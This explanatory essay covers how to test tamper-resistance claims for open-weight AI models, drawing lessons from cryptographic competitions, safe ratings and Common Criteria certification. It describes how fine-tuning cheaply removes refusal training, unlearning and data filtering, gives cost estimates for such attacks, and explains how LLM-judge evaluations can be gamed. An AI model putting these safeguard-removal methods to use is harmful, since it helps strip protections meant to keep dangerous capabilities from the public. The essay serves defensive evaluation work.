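# Testing AI Tamper Resistance: Lessons from Cryptographic Competitions and Security Certification

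## What a tamper-resistance claim is and how security claims have been tested

In artificial intelligence, tamper resistance is the degree to which a model's safeguards survive changes to the model while it stays useful. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A tamper-resistance claim is a developer's statement that a model's safeguards will withstand attempts to remove them, and a complete claim specifies the attacker and the attacker's budget. Cryptographers and makers of security products have made similar claims for decades and have built public procedures for checking them, some of which worked well while others failed badly. AI has very few comparable procedures so far.

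### Weights, safeguards and tampering

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that uses them. To answer a prompt, the program runs the prompt and the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, whose intermediate results are called activations. Developers set the weights by training. In pretraining, usually the most expensive part, they adjust the weights little by little until the model is good at predicting the text in an enormous collection. Fine-tuning is much the same procedure on a smaller scale. Someone takes a finished model and adjusts its weights further on a small dataset, in steps that each use a batch of examples.

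A safeguard is anything that a developer builds into or around a model to stop harmful use. The most common is trained refusal, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it refuses harmful requests in general. Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that already has it, while data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the pretraining data. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also filter what users type and what the model returns.

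People get past safeguards in two ways. Jailbreaking changes only the prompt, wording a request so that the model complies with something it would normally refuse. Tampering changes the model's weights or activations, most often by fine-tuning. This difference determines whether a test is meaningful for an open-weight model, as Che, Casper and colleagues showed in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They applied eight unlearning methods to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt-based attacks and six tampering attacks. They measured the results with a multiple-choice biology test that stands in for bioweapons expertise, on which random guessing scores about 25%.

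The original model scored 70%. Representation rerouting, the unlearning method with the best overall results, cut that to 26%. The best prompt-based attack raised the score to only 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An evaluator who had tried only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Che and colleagues also found that an attacker could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps of fine-tuning, which is very little training.

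The boundary isn't exact. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can manipulate prompts or activations without retraining anything, and with far fewer resources. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning alone is therefore an incomplete notion of tamper resistance.

### Why the safeguard must hold without its maker

A company that serves a model from its own machines can watch for misuse, ban accounts and fix mistakes. It loses these abilities once the weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. But OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people using their copies of gpt-oss-120b, an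 open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Filters outside the model don't help either, because users who have the weights can run the model without them.

So any remaining protection has to be in the weights and work without the maker's help. Locks and smartcards are in the same position, because a thief can take one home and work on it for a month without the manufacturer finding out.

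Some developers now plan for this. In December 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, adopted a policy that requires it to test candidates for open release without the safeguards of its online service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). That is a sensible start, but a hostile user would also fine-tune the model after switching off the filters. OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss this way for *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025). They fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the result with other open and closed models. The American company Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the worst-case capabilities of its Inkling models, which it describes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*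 (2026).

Those two studies measure how dangerous a model is once its safeguards are gone, not how hard the safeguards are to remove. If the model without safeguards adds little to what people can already download, as Thinking Machines concluded about Inkling, it matters little whether the safeguards survive. But a developer can use this defence only if its model is not far ahead of other open-weight models in the dangerous areas. A developer whose model is well ahead has to show that the safeguards hold or else withhold the weights.

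### A lock without a key

Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker who has the device also knows how it works. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should not depend on the secrecy of its design, and that it should do no harm if the system fell into enemy hands. The modern version of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. The key is a short secret that is easy to replace and to keep apart from the machine. AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data, has 2^128 possible keys at its smallest key size, or roughly 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who knows every detail of the design still cannot feasibly try them all, while the owner of the key can decrypt immediately.

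Honest users and attackers download the same file when they get an open-weight model, and honest users have no key or other secret that attackers lack. An attacker doesn't face an infeasible search, only the work of training the dangerous behaviour or knowledge back in. Casper and colleagues accept that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defender can only hope to make the job onerous. A tamper-resistance claim is therefore always a claim about how much work an attacker must do.

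*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence called TAR, in which the developer trains the model against simulated tampering. Its threat model gives the attacker full access to the weights and a limited amount of computing, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. It excludes attackers who could use a significant fraction of the computing used for the original pretraining, because they could train an unprotected model instead. That alternative limits how much work any safeguard can add for an attacker.

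An attacker can sometimes undo a safeguard for very little money. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards stringent data filtering as one of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models, and its post *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. The post is based on *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers trained protein models with up to 3 billion weights on data from which they had removed viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left them about as good at the rest. Fine-tuning on the missing viral families then restored the lost performance, using about $80 of computing for the largest model. An attacker would also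 need the relevant data, which may be the harder part in some fields, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

The difficulty of tampering is only half of the claim, since the model also has to remain worth using. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. In tests by Che and colleagues, TAR resisted tampering far better than the other seven methods, and the best attack brought the biology score back to only 36%. But the model's score on a conversation test, measured from 0 to 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and it often had trouble writing fluently.

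Among familiar security products, a safe is probably the closest comparison to an open-weight model with tamper-resistant safeguards. A smartcard's designers can try to hide a secret key in the chip, but a safe in a burglar's garage has no secret that would stop him from cutting through the door. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The buyer therefore knows what kind of attacker and tools the safe should resist, and for how long. The comparison fails once an attack succeeds, because a burglar must start again on the next safe, while someone who strips the safeguards from a model can post the result online for everybody else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models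 fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

### Competitions and certificates

There are two traditions for checking security claims. In one, the cryptographic competition, a committee, often at the US standards agency NIST, publishes a call for a certain kind of algorithm. Designers submit complete public specifications, which anyone may then attack, and designers of rival entries have a strong incentive to do so. Over several rounds, the committee drops entries that are broken or doubtful, then picks one or more winners. Confidence in a winner comes from years of failed attacks by capable people. The US government ran the first such competition in the 1970s, which produced the Data Encryption Standard (DES). A later one produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and NIST has since used the method for hash functions and for ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers.

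Bernstein (2024), who has been both an organiser and an entrant, surveys this history in *Cryptographic competitions*. He quotes a NIST advisory committee that investigated how a flawed random-number generator, Dual EC DRBG, had got into a NIST standard, and that strongly encouraged open competitions as a remedy. He agrees that competitions may be the best approach available, but he also describes their failures. DES had a key short enough for attackers to exploit. During the AES process, experts described a common way of programming the winning cipher as "not vulnerable to timing attacks", in which an attacker learns secrets from how long a computation takes. They were wrong, and Bernstein reports that the mistake still causes security problems.

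Certification evaluates products, and its best-known form is Common Criteria, an international standard with graded assurance levels. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar et al., 2023) describes the process. The vendor writes a security target, a document that specifies the product and the security requirements it should meet. An accredited laboratory, usually independent, checks the product against that document. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, and the buyer relies on it without repeating the tests. The process takes months or even years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Many vendors still pay for it, and the paper's dataset contains 1,631 active certificates and 3,725 archived ones. Researchers have found critical flaws even in products certified at high levels, including flaws that let an attacker recover private keys.

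AI developers could use both competitions and certification. TAR and data filtering are general methods, like ciphers, so a competition could show which resists attack best. A released model is a product in one fixed configuration, and the people who download it, like buyers of security products, want to know whether that particular model does what its developer claims.

### Claims that nobody can compare

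Designers of a defence mostly choose their own attacks, data and measures of success. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists which of six measures of harm and usefulness four defence papers used. Two papers shared MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but no two shared a measure of harm. Attack budgets also differ. Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) claims resistance to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for models trained on filtered data. Maiwald and colleagues give their result in dollars.

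Tamper-resistance results are hard to compare when some count training examples and others count training steps, each of which uses a whole batch of examples. Casper and colleagues observe that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, whereas the best defences last only several hundred steps when outsiders attack them. The outsiders' figure may well be much lower, but nobody can tell without knowing the batch size. At 64 examples per step, which Tamirisa and colleagues used in some of their own tests, ten thousand examples come to about 156 steps, fewer than the several hundred that outsiders needed.

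The better evidence that published claims are fragile comes from Qi and colleagues, who repeated the original tests. One defence they tested was RepNoise, whose designers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the designers' own model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples, which the original code had not done, and ran the attack five times with different random orders. This change alone made the defence fail in some runs. A real attacker can try as many times as the budget allows and needs to succeed only once, so a defence that fails in some runs is nearly as bad as one that fails in all of them.

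People have begun to base decisions on tamper-resistance claims. Under DeepSeek's policy, the company may not publish the weights of a model in its highest risk tier without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. In 2024, Qi and colleagues noted that policymakers, including NIST, had started to suggest durable safeguards as a way to manage the risks of open-weight models. But when Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of leading open-weight models, they found that most contained no tampering tests. They knew of only one model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

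The older traditions suggest an order of steps for developing a standard. First, someone has to write the claim in a form that an outsider could prove wrong. Designers can then enter their defences in an open competition, and the organisers can invite the public to attack them. The successful attacks belong in a test battery that every later model must face, and evaluators can grade the results by the resources an attack requires. Someone must also choose those evaluators and keep them independent of the developers whose models they judge, and someone must maintain the certificate and withdraw it when a better attack appears. A regulator could then write a definite requirement into a rule.

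## Writing a claim that can be tested

No attack can refute the statement "our model resists malicious fine-tuning". If an outsider removes the safeguards with a thousand training examples, the developer can reply that a thousand is a lot, or that the altered model's answers weren't dangerous. Older security regimes rule out such replies by defining in advance what the attacker may use and what counts as a break.

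### Bits of security

Cryptographers measure strength in bits. A cipher offers 128 bits of security if the best attack on it takes about 2^128 operations, and each further bit doubles the work. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try 2^128 of them. If somebody publishes an attack that takes 2^100 operations, the claim of 128 bits is false, even though the attack needs too much computation for anyone to carry out. Cryptographers can therefore often refute a claim on paper, long before any user is harmed.

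The claim also needs a definition of a break. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, part of the agency's call for algorithms that can withstand quantum computers, sets a demanding one for general-purpose encryption. In the textbook version, the attacker picks two messages, receives the encryption of one of them and has to tell which message was encrypted. Before answering, the attacker may ask for the decryption of up to 2^64 other ciphertexts. An attacker who does noticeably better than guessing has broken the scheme, even without finding the key.

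Measuring security in bits was a problem for NIST, however, because nobody knew how fast or expensive quantum computers would be, or what new attacks they would make possible. *Envisioning the Future of Cyber Security in Post-Quantum Era* (Darzi, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual summary that Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, halves a cipher's effective key length, which would leave AES with a 128-bit key only 64 bits of security. But NIST points out that the algorithm needs a very long sequence of operations, which is hard to carry out. If a quantum computer can perform only 2^40 operations in sequence, roughly a year's work for the designs NIST had in mind, the attack takes 2^130 operations in total, compared with 2^106 if it can perform 2^64 in sequence.

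NIST gave up on exact figures and set five categories, each defined by an attack on an algorithm that experts already understood well. Two of the attacks search for a collision in a hash function, which condenses any file into a short fingerprint. A collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint.

| Category | Breaking the scheme must cost at least as much as | NIST's estimate for a conventional computer |
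|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding a 128-bit AES key | 2^143 elementary operations |
| 2 | Finding a collision in a 256-bit hash function | 2^146 |
| 3 | Finding a 192-bit AES key | 2^207 |
| 4 | Finding a collision in a 384-bit hash function | 2^210 |
| 5 | Finding a 256-bit AES key | 2^272 |

The first figure exceeds 2^128 because testing a single key takes about 2^15 elementary operations. An attack must require at least as many resources as the reference attack by every measure that NIST considers relevant, so a designer can't choose only a measure that favors the scheme. If quantum computers turn out to be cheaper than expected, attacks on both the new scheme and AES become easier, and the comparison may well still hold.

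### Minutes and tools

People who test safes work with far smaller margins. UL 687, a standard for burglary-resistant safes from the American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories, covers ten classes, from TL-15 to TXTL-60X6 (UL, 2009). TL means the safe resists tools, TR adds cutting torches and TX adds explosives. The first number is how many minutes the safe resists attack.

American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes the test for a TL-15 rating, in which two skilled attackers try to open the door or cut a hole of at least six square inches. They may use drills with bits up to half an inch across, among other tools. In the TL-30 test, they get twice as long and also have power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe. According to Safe and Vault Store, an American dealer, the testers have the manufacturer's blueprints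 and can take a safe apart beforehand.

A safe therefore has to withstand people who know where to drill, and a real burglar would need far longer than 15 minutes. But the basic ratings cover only the door and front face, so the back of a TL-30 safe is untested. For that reason UL has separate classes for safes that resist attack on all six sides. It marks them "X6", which lets buyers see from the label which sides the rating covers.

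### The Windows certificate

The scope of a Common Criteria certificate is set out in a much longer document, the security target. The vendor can base this document on a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for a class of products, such as operating systems. If those requirements are weak, a product can pass a thorough evaluation and still be easy to attack.

In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had been certified at EAL4, the fourth of seven assurance levels. Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) is admirably exact in many ways. It names the service pack, one additional patch and eight models of Compaq and Dell computer. It lists nine threats, such as a user reading data that someone else left behind, and sets out the assumptions, the requirements and an argument that connects them. But it excludes e-mail services, web-based applications and firewall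 functions, which are among the first parts of a server that a stranger on the internet would reach.

The assumptions weakened the claim more. Microsoft used a profile from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which is meant for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community". It covers inadvertent or casual attempts to get past security, and the NSA warns against using it where determined, well-funded attackers are a concern. The profile assumes that administrators are neither careless nor hostile. It also assumes that every other system on the network is under the same management and follows the same rules, which excludes an ordinary internet connection.

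In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro, then a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, put this into plainer English. He advised users not to connect the computer to the internet or run e-mail on it, and to install software only if they trusted its developer completely. He compared an assurance level without its requirements to a guarantee that a program very reliably paints the screen red, when the customer needed black. He concluded that Microsoft had spent millions of dollars to show that Windows met inadequate requirements.

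Shapiro overstated part of his case when he wrote that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), from the US government body that oversaw the evaluation, records that the laboratory installed five configurations, ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on each and devised further tests of its own. NIAP also did not expect users to be trustworthy, and allowed that they might try to bypass the controls. Under the NSA's profile, users are expected to cooperate, so two official documents about the same certificate disagreed on who the attacker was. Shapiro's main objection still stands, because better testing can't make up for requirements that leave out the serious attackers. He also conceded that no better operating-system profile existed at the time and that commercial versions of Linux and Unix did no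 better.

The documents were all public, and the trade article *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) said that the certificate made Windows "securable" rather than secure. But "EAL4" indicates only how thoroughly a laboratory checked the product, not how strong an attacker it can resist. The NSA's profile required only EAL3, so Microsoft got a higher grade than it needed, but the product still had to resist only the same mild attacker. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that people often overstate what an assurance level means.

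Two of the profile's assumptions would not hold for an open-weight model: that nobody will physically modify the hardware and software that enforce security, and that administrators are trustworthy. Common Criteria's *Errata / Interpretation for CC:2022* (2025) still describes the second as the typical assumption. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model becomes its administrator and can modify whatever they like, so a tamper-resistance claim that made both assumptions would exclude every attacker.

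### What to count

A safe is rated against an attack budget measured in minutes. Developers and researchers have used at least six units to budget attacks on models, and each unit leaves something out.

| Unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning steps | The size of the model and the amount of text in each step |
| Training examples | The length of the examples and how often the attacker repeats them |
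| Tokens | The size of the model |
| Arithmetic operations | The attacker's time, skill and data |
| Money | The date, since computing gets cheaper |
| Hours | The number of chips or people at work |

Steps are probably the most misleading, because the number sounds large when the attack is cheap. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The arithmetic is easy to check for the budget of 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so for a model with 7 billion weights:

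6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations

If the attacker rents a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the whole attack takes just under nine hours and costs about $26. With 64 such chips, it takes about eight minutes and costs roughly the same. The same 10,000 steps on a model a hundred times larger would cost about $2,600, so a reader can't judge the cost of an attack from the number of steps alone.

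Operations are a better basis for the computing budget, because anyone can convert them into money at the current price. But they leave out human work, such as choosing a dataset and a learning rate, and an attacker's first choices often fail. A developer who counts only the final successful run understates the effort the attack took, and a tester who gives up after one configuration makes the defence look stronger than it is. A fair budget covers every run, including the failures, and sets separate limits on people's time and on data. Common Criteria evaluators combine different resources into a points score called attack potential, but a claim can simply list them.

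NIST's approach suggests using a reference attack as another unit. For a safeguard that removes knowledge, an obvious reference is the cost of teaching the same knowledge to a similar model that never had it. If an attacker can undo the safeguard for much less, the knowledge was still partly there. If the two costs are about equal, the developer has removed as much as anyone could. As chips improve, this comparison would stay useful longer than a dollar figure. But it sets a much lower minimum than breaking AES does, since Maiwald and colleagues could teach a filtered protein model what it had missed for about $80.

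### Who decides that an attack worked

Anyone can check whether an attacker has broken a cipher, because the attacker must name the right message or produce the key. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that "harmful" output has no formal definition, so somebody has to judge whether an output is harmful.

To decide whether an attack had worked, researchers at first searched the model's output for set phrases, then mostly switched to having another language model judge it. Rando and colleagues see several problems with using a model as the judge. Many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is useless. An attack can also fool the judge along with the model. And a developer can build the same judge into the defence, block everything it flags and get a perfect score.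 Non-experts aren't reliable judges either, because they can't tell, for example, whether instructions for a bomb would work.

Multiple-choice tests need no judge, which is a good reason to use them to test knowledge of dangerous biology. But they measure something narrower than harm, since a model may pick the right answer and still be no help in a laboratory. Testers also have to keep the questions out of the attacker's training data. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks a model to repeat a harmful text. If the model complies, that shows no real weakness, because the attacker already had the text. Fine-tuning a model on the test's answers would be equally uninformative.

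An attack that wrecks the model isn't a full success. Rando and colleagues argue that the attacker must be able to teach the model something new without harming its usefulness. They also observe that attackers don't need to preserve a model's general abilities if they can still get the harmful information. For example, someone who wants help with a virus won't care if the model can no longer write poems, but will care if it can no longer follow a long conversation. A usefulness condition should therefore cover the abilities that the misuse depends on. It should also state how much loss is allowed. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, sets the limit at 10%.

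The defender also needs a usefulness condition, or a model that refuses everything would pass. No formula can completely define usefulness. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant about their next meeting and gets the correct but useless answer that it is the one after the current meeting. The paper defines AI security as a game of the kind cryptographers use, with rules for what the attacker can see and change. But the game ends with a yes-or-no test of whether the output was helpful and harmless, and the paper leaves the content of that test to people. In practice, the defender has to name particular tests in the claim and accept that they are stand-ins for that judgment.

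### The missing hardness assumption

A cryptographer might object that a tamper-resistance claim written this way resembles a cryptographic claim but lacks its mathematical basis. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) explains that the security of practical encryption rests on hardness assumptions. Cryptographers prove that breaking a scheme would also disprove a specific assumption, for example that no efficient method solves a certain mathematical problem. They can then study that problem on its own, often for decades. Nobody has found a hard problem that an attacker must solve to retrain a language model.

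The objection is right about the difference, but a claim does not need a proof to be testable. Hardness assumptions are unproven, and Judson and Feigenbaum note that one inspired idea could overturn an assumption that a deployed scheme relies on. NIST did not require entrants to submit a security proof. According to Villa and colleagues, designers in the early days of modern cryptography had only heuristic arguments, and an algorithm was considered secure until somebody found an attack. Those early claims were still refutable, and many attackers refuted them.

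A hardness assumption adds confidence about attacks that nobody has tried, because everyone who has failed to solve the underlying problem has indirectly tested the scheme. Evidence about a model covers the attacks that testers ran and perhaps some similar ones. The defender of a cipher can also double the attacker's work by adding one bit to the key, with little extra computation, and no known safeguard for open weights has that advantage. A developer therefore has no basis for promising security against every feasible attacker. The developer can still support a claim of security against two engineers with a few hundred dollars if enough people with similar skills and budgets have seriously tried to break the safeguard and failed.

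A mathematical proof would not necessarily help either. For some image classifiers, researchers can already prove that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these proofs, called certificates, don't yet make a model secure. They guarantee only that the answer stays the same, and the answer may have been wrong to begin with. A classifier that gives the same answer to every image would earn a certificate for all of them. The usual certificates are also unlikely to cover an attacker who rotates the picture. Like the Windows certificate, they are sound but cover less than the buyer thinks.

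### A security target for a model

The table below restates "our model resists malicious fine-tuning" as a claim that a test could disprove. The model is invented, and so are all the numbers except the two biology scores, which match those Che and colleagues measured before and after unlearning.

| Part | Claim |
|---|---|
| Product | One file of 8 billion weights, which the developer identifies by its fingerprint. |
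| Asset | The absence of hazardous biology knowledge. The model scores 26% on 1,000 unpublished questions with four choices each. Without the safeguard it scores 70%. |
| Usefulness | The safeguard costs the model no more than 5% of its score on named tests of reasoning and conversation. |
| Attacker | Two engineers who are experienced in fine-tuning, have no biology training and know the safeguard's full design and code. |
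| Access | All the weights. The attackers may change weights, activations and prompts in any way. |
| Budget | 2 × 10^20 operations, 80 hours of work in total and any text that is free online. Failed runs count. |
| Success threshold | An altered model scores at least 48% on the biology questions and keeps at least 90% of its scores for reasoning and conversation. |
| Exclusions | Giving the model documents to consult as it answers; taking the knowledge from another model; every field except biology. |
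| Expiry | Twelve months after the evaluation, or as soon as somebody shows a successful attack within the budget. |

The threshold of 48% is halfway from 26% back to 70%. Developers and critics could argue for another figure, but they should do so before the test. With 1,000 questions, luck typically moves a score by one or two percentage points. Attackers who make fifty models and submit the best will tend to pick one whose score was raised by luck, so the testers should score that model again on fresh questions. The questions are secret, so an outsider who wants to refute the claim needs somebody independent to hold them and score the altered model.

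At the prices assumed earlier, the computing budget comes to about $420, which is 16 times the cost of the 300-million-token attack but less than many people spend on a phone. A developer could claim resistance to a larger budget, but would then need a safeguard that withstands attacks on that budget.

The exclusions deserve the most scrutiny. Leaving out attackers who already have another model with the same knowledge is reasonable, because they don't need this one. The exclusion for documents is harder to defend. Casper and colleagues describe a model that knew nothing about biological threats but could still answer questions about them when its prompt included a suitable textbook or paper. They know of no safeguard that both blocks this and resists tampering, so an honest developer has to exclude it for now. But real attackers are likely to use this method, because giving the model a textbook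 takes almost no effort.

Having an independent body write the target would not be enough to prevent this, since the NSA, not Microsoft, wrote the profile that assumed friendly users. Putting the limits in the rating's name, as UL does, would help more. This model's rating might read "biology knowledge in the weights, $420, 80 hours, no documents", and a buyer could see at once which attackers it does not cover.

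## Running an open competition between defences

One laboratory can test one claim that a model's safeguards resist certain attackers. When a dozen designers claim that their safeguards resist the same attackers, someone has to compare the safeguards, and the designers' own tests are a poor way to do it. Cryptographers had the same problem with ciphers, so they held competitions that judged every entry under the same rules.

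### From call to standard

The organisers first publish a call, which states what kind of algorithm they want, how strong it must be and how they will judge it. A mistake in the call affects every entry. In its competition for a new hash function, SHA-3, NIST asked for designs in which finding a file that matches a given fingerprint would take up to 2^512 operations. Bernstein calls that level of security useless, but the winner had to meet it and is considerably larger and slower as a result. This may lead some programmers to use something weaker, or nothing.

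Next, the organisers set submission rules, which require each team to send a full specification and usually working software. Bernstein organised CAESAR, a competition for ciphers that also detect altered messages, and required software with a common interface so that anyone could measure all entries the same way. Teams also had to explain their design choices and analyse how somebody could hide a weakness in such a cipher.

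Cryptanalysts, who look for attacks, publish what they find, and each round of a year or so leaves fewer entries to study. CAESAR's committee of 17 cryptographers had to base its decisions on published analyses, but didn't have to write its own. Bernstein thought that requiring members to write analyses would put people off serving, and he wanted their judgment about risks that nobody had yet turned into an attack.

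| Competition | Accepted entries | Finalists | Selected | Months from submission deadline to selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 15 | 5 | 1 | 28 |
| SHA-3 | 51 | 5 | 1 | 48 |
| CAESAR | 57 | 7 | 6 | 59 |
| Post-quantum | 69 | 7, plus 8 alternates | 4, then 1 more | 56 for the first 4 |

After NIST selects a winning algorithm, the agency still has to turn it into a standard precise enough for programmers to follow, and users then have to adopt it. The post-quantum process, which seeks replacements for algorithms that a large quantum computer could break, shows how long this takes. Teams submitted their entries in November 2017. According to NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a page updated in June 2026, the first three standards came out in August 2024 and a fourth is still in development. In October 2026 NIST published *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, its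 report on moving to the new algorithms.

The two main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, are both based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, so one advance could weaken both. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reported a theoretical attack on lattices of this type, though the standards remain secure against it. NIST has chosen HQC, which doesn't use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM. SecurityWeek reports that HQC was the only fourth-round scheme chosen for standardisation. But its standard was still unfinished in early December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026).

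NIST opened an additional call for signature schemes in 2022, partly to find alternatives to lattice-based ones. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists the entries remaining after 18 months of second-round evaluation. The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026) gives the expected length of the next round as about two years.

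### Breaks, early and late

Competitions are good at exposing weak designs before anyone depends on them. Cryptanalysts broke five of the 15 AES entries within a year. The mathematical design of the winner, Rijndael, has held up for a quarter of a century. Bernstein reported that nothing had publicly gone wrong with any of CAESAR's six winners in the 43 months after their selection.

Other breaks came uncomfortably late. SIKE, a post-quantum entry for agreeing on keys, used a method its designers had first published in 2011. Google and Cloudflare tried it in a large-scale experiment, and its supporters advertised that it had gone "a decade unscathed". In July 2022 NIST advanced it to a fourth round and called it an attractive candidate because its keys were small. Within weeks, two groups independently found ways to break it. Breaking its largest parameters was supposed to take an attacker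 2^256 operations, but researchers soon did it in 11 seconds.

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, reached the final seven. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed how to recover a key for its smallest parameters in a weekend on a laptop. Both schemes had survived for more than a decade before they were broken. NIST standardised neither, so the process arguably worked, but either could have been among the winners if NIST had chosen a year earlier.

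In 2008, the European competition eSTREAM chose F-FCSR as one of eight winning ciphers for encrypting streams of data. Cryptanalysts then found a very efficient attack that needed only 13 megabytes of the cipher's output, and the organisers withdrew F-FCSR five months after selecting it.

AES failed in a different way, through the software that ran it rather than the cipher's mathematics. Fast AES software replaced much of the arithmetic with lookups in a table, at positions that depended on the key. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so a lookup is slightly faster if the program has recently used the same part of the table. An attacker who times enough encryptions can work out the key. NIST and Rijndael's designers had both judged table lookups safe from timing attacks, but in 2005 Bernstein recovered a complete AES key from a server this way. Adding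 more rounds of encryption would not have prevented the attack.

### Too few people to attack everything

When an attack takes years, Bernstein thinks the reason is usually that few people are able and willing to do public cryptanalysis, and they have a huge number of proposals to look at. An attack may also take years because each idea depends on the one before. A competition attracts some cryptanalysts, but it also leads designers to produce proposals that would not otherwise exist, so it is unclear whether each entry gets more attention than it would have without a competition.

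Narrowing the field helps, though perhaps not enough. After NIST named the five AES finalists, the public had nine months to comment, and NIST announced the winner five months later. NESSIE, a European project that evaluated ciphers, complained that the work on the finalists' security had been very limited compared with the 17 person-years IBM had spent on DES. Cryptanalysts may also concentrate on the fastest entries, which look easiest to break and most likely to win, so that the slower ones survive partly because they get less scrutiny.

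AI may relieve some of the shortage. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) reports that AI agents helped find failures in eight published constructions, although people still had to decide which findings were real.

Bernstein suggests three partial remedies: simplifying security goals so that attackers have less to cover, recording the attacks that experts think nobody has explored, and allowing more time. All three would suit a competition between safeguards. Few of the many people who can fine-tune a model have seriously attacked a tamper-resistance defence.

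### Speed against security margin

Most ciphers repeat the same scrambling step, called a round, many times. Attackers practise on versions with fewer rounds. The gap between the number of rounds they can break and the number in the full cipher is a convenient measure of its security margin, or how far attacks can improve before users are in danger. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (July 2026) reported that an AI model had sped up an attack on seven rounds by a factor of at least 200. The attack still needs an impractical amount of data, and the full cipher keeps a margin of three rounds.

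Serpent, generally regarded as the AES runner-up, had a much larger security margin than Rijndael. Eli Biham, one of Serpent's designers, put the minimum safe number of rounds at 8 for Rijndael and 17 for Serpent. Rijndael therefore had 25% more rounds than the minimum, while Serpent, with 32, had 88% more. NIST's final report described security as the most important factor in the evaluation, and rated Rijndael's margin as adequate and Serpent's as high. NIST still chose Rijndael, and its only complaints about Serpent concerned performance.

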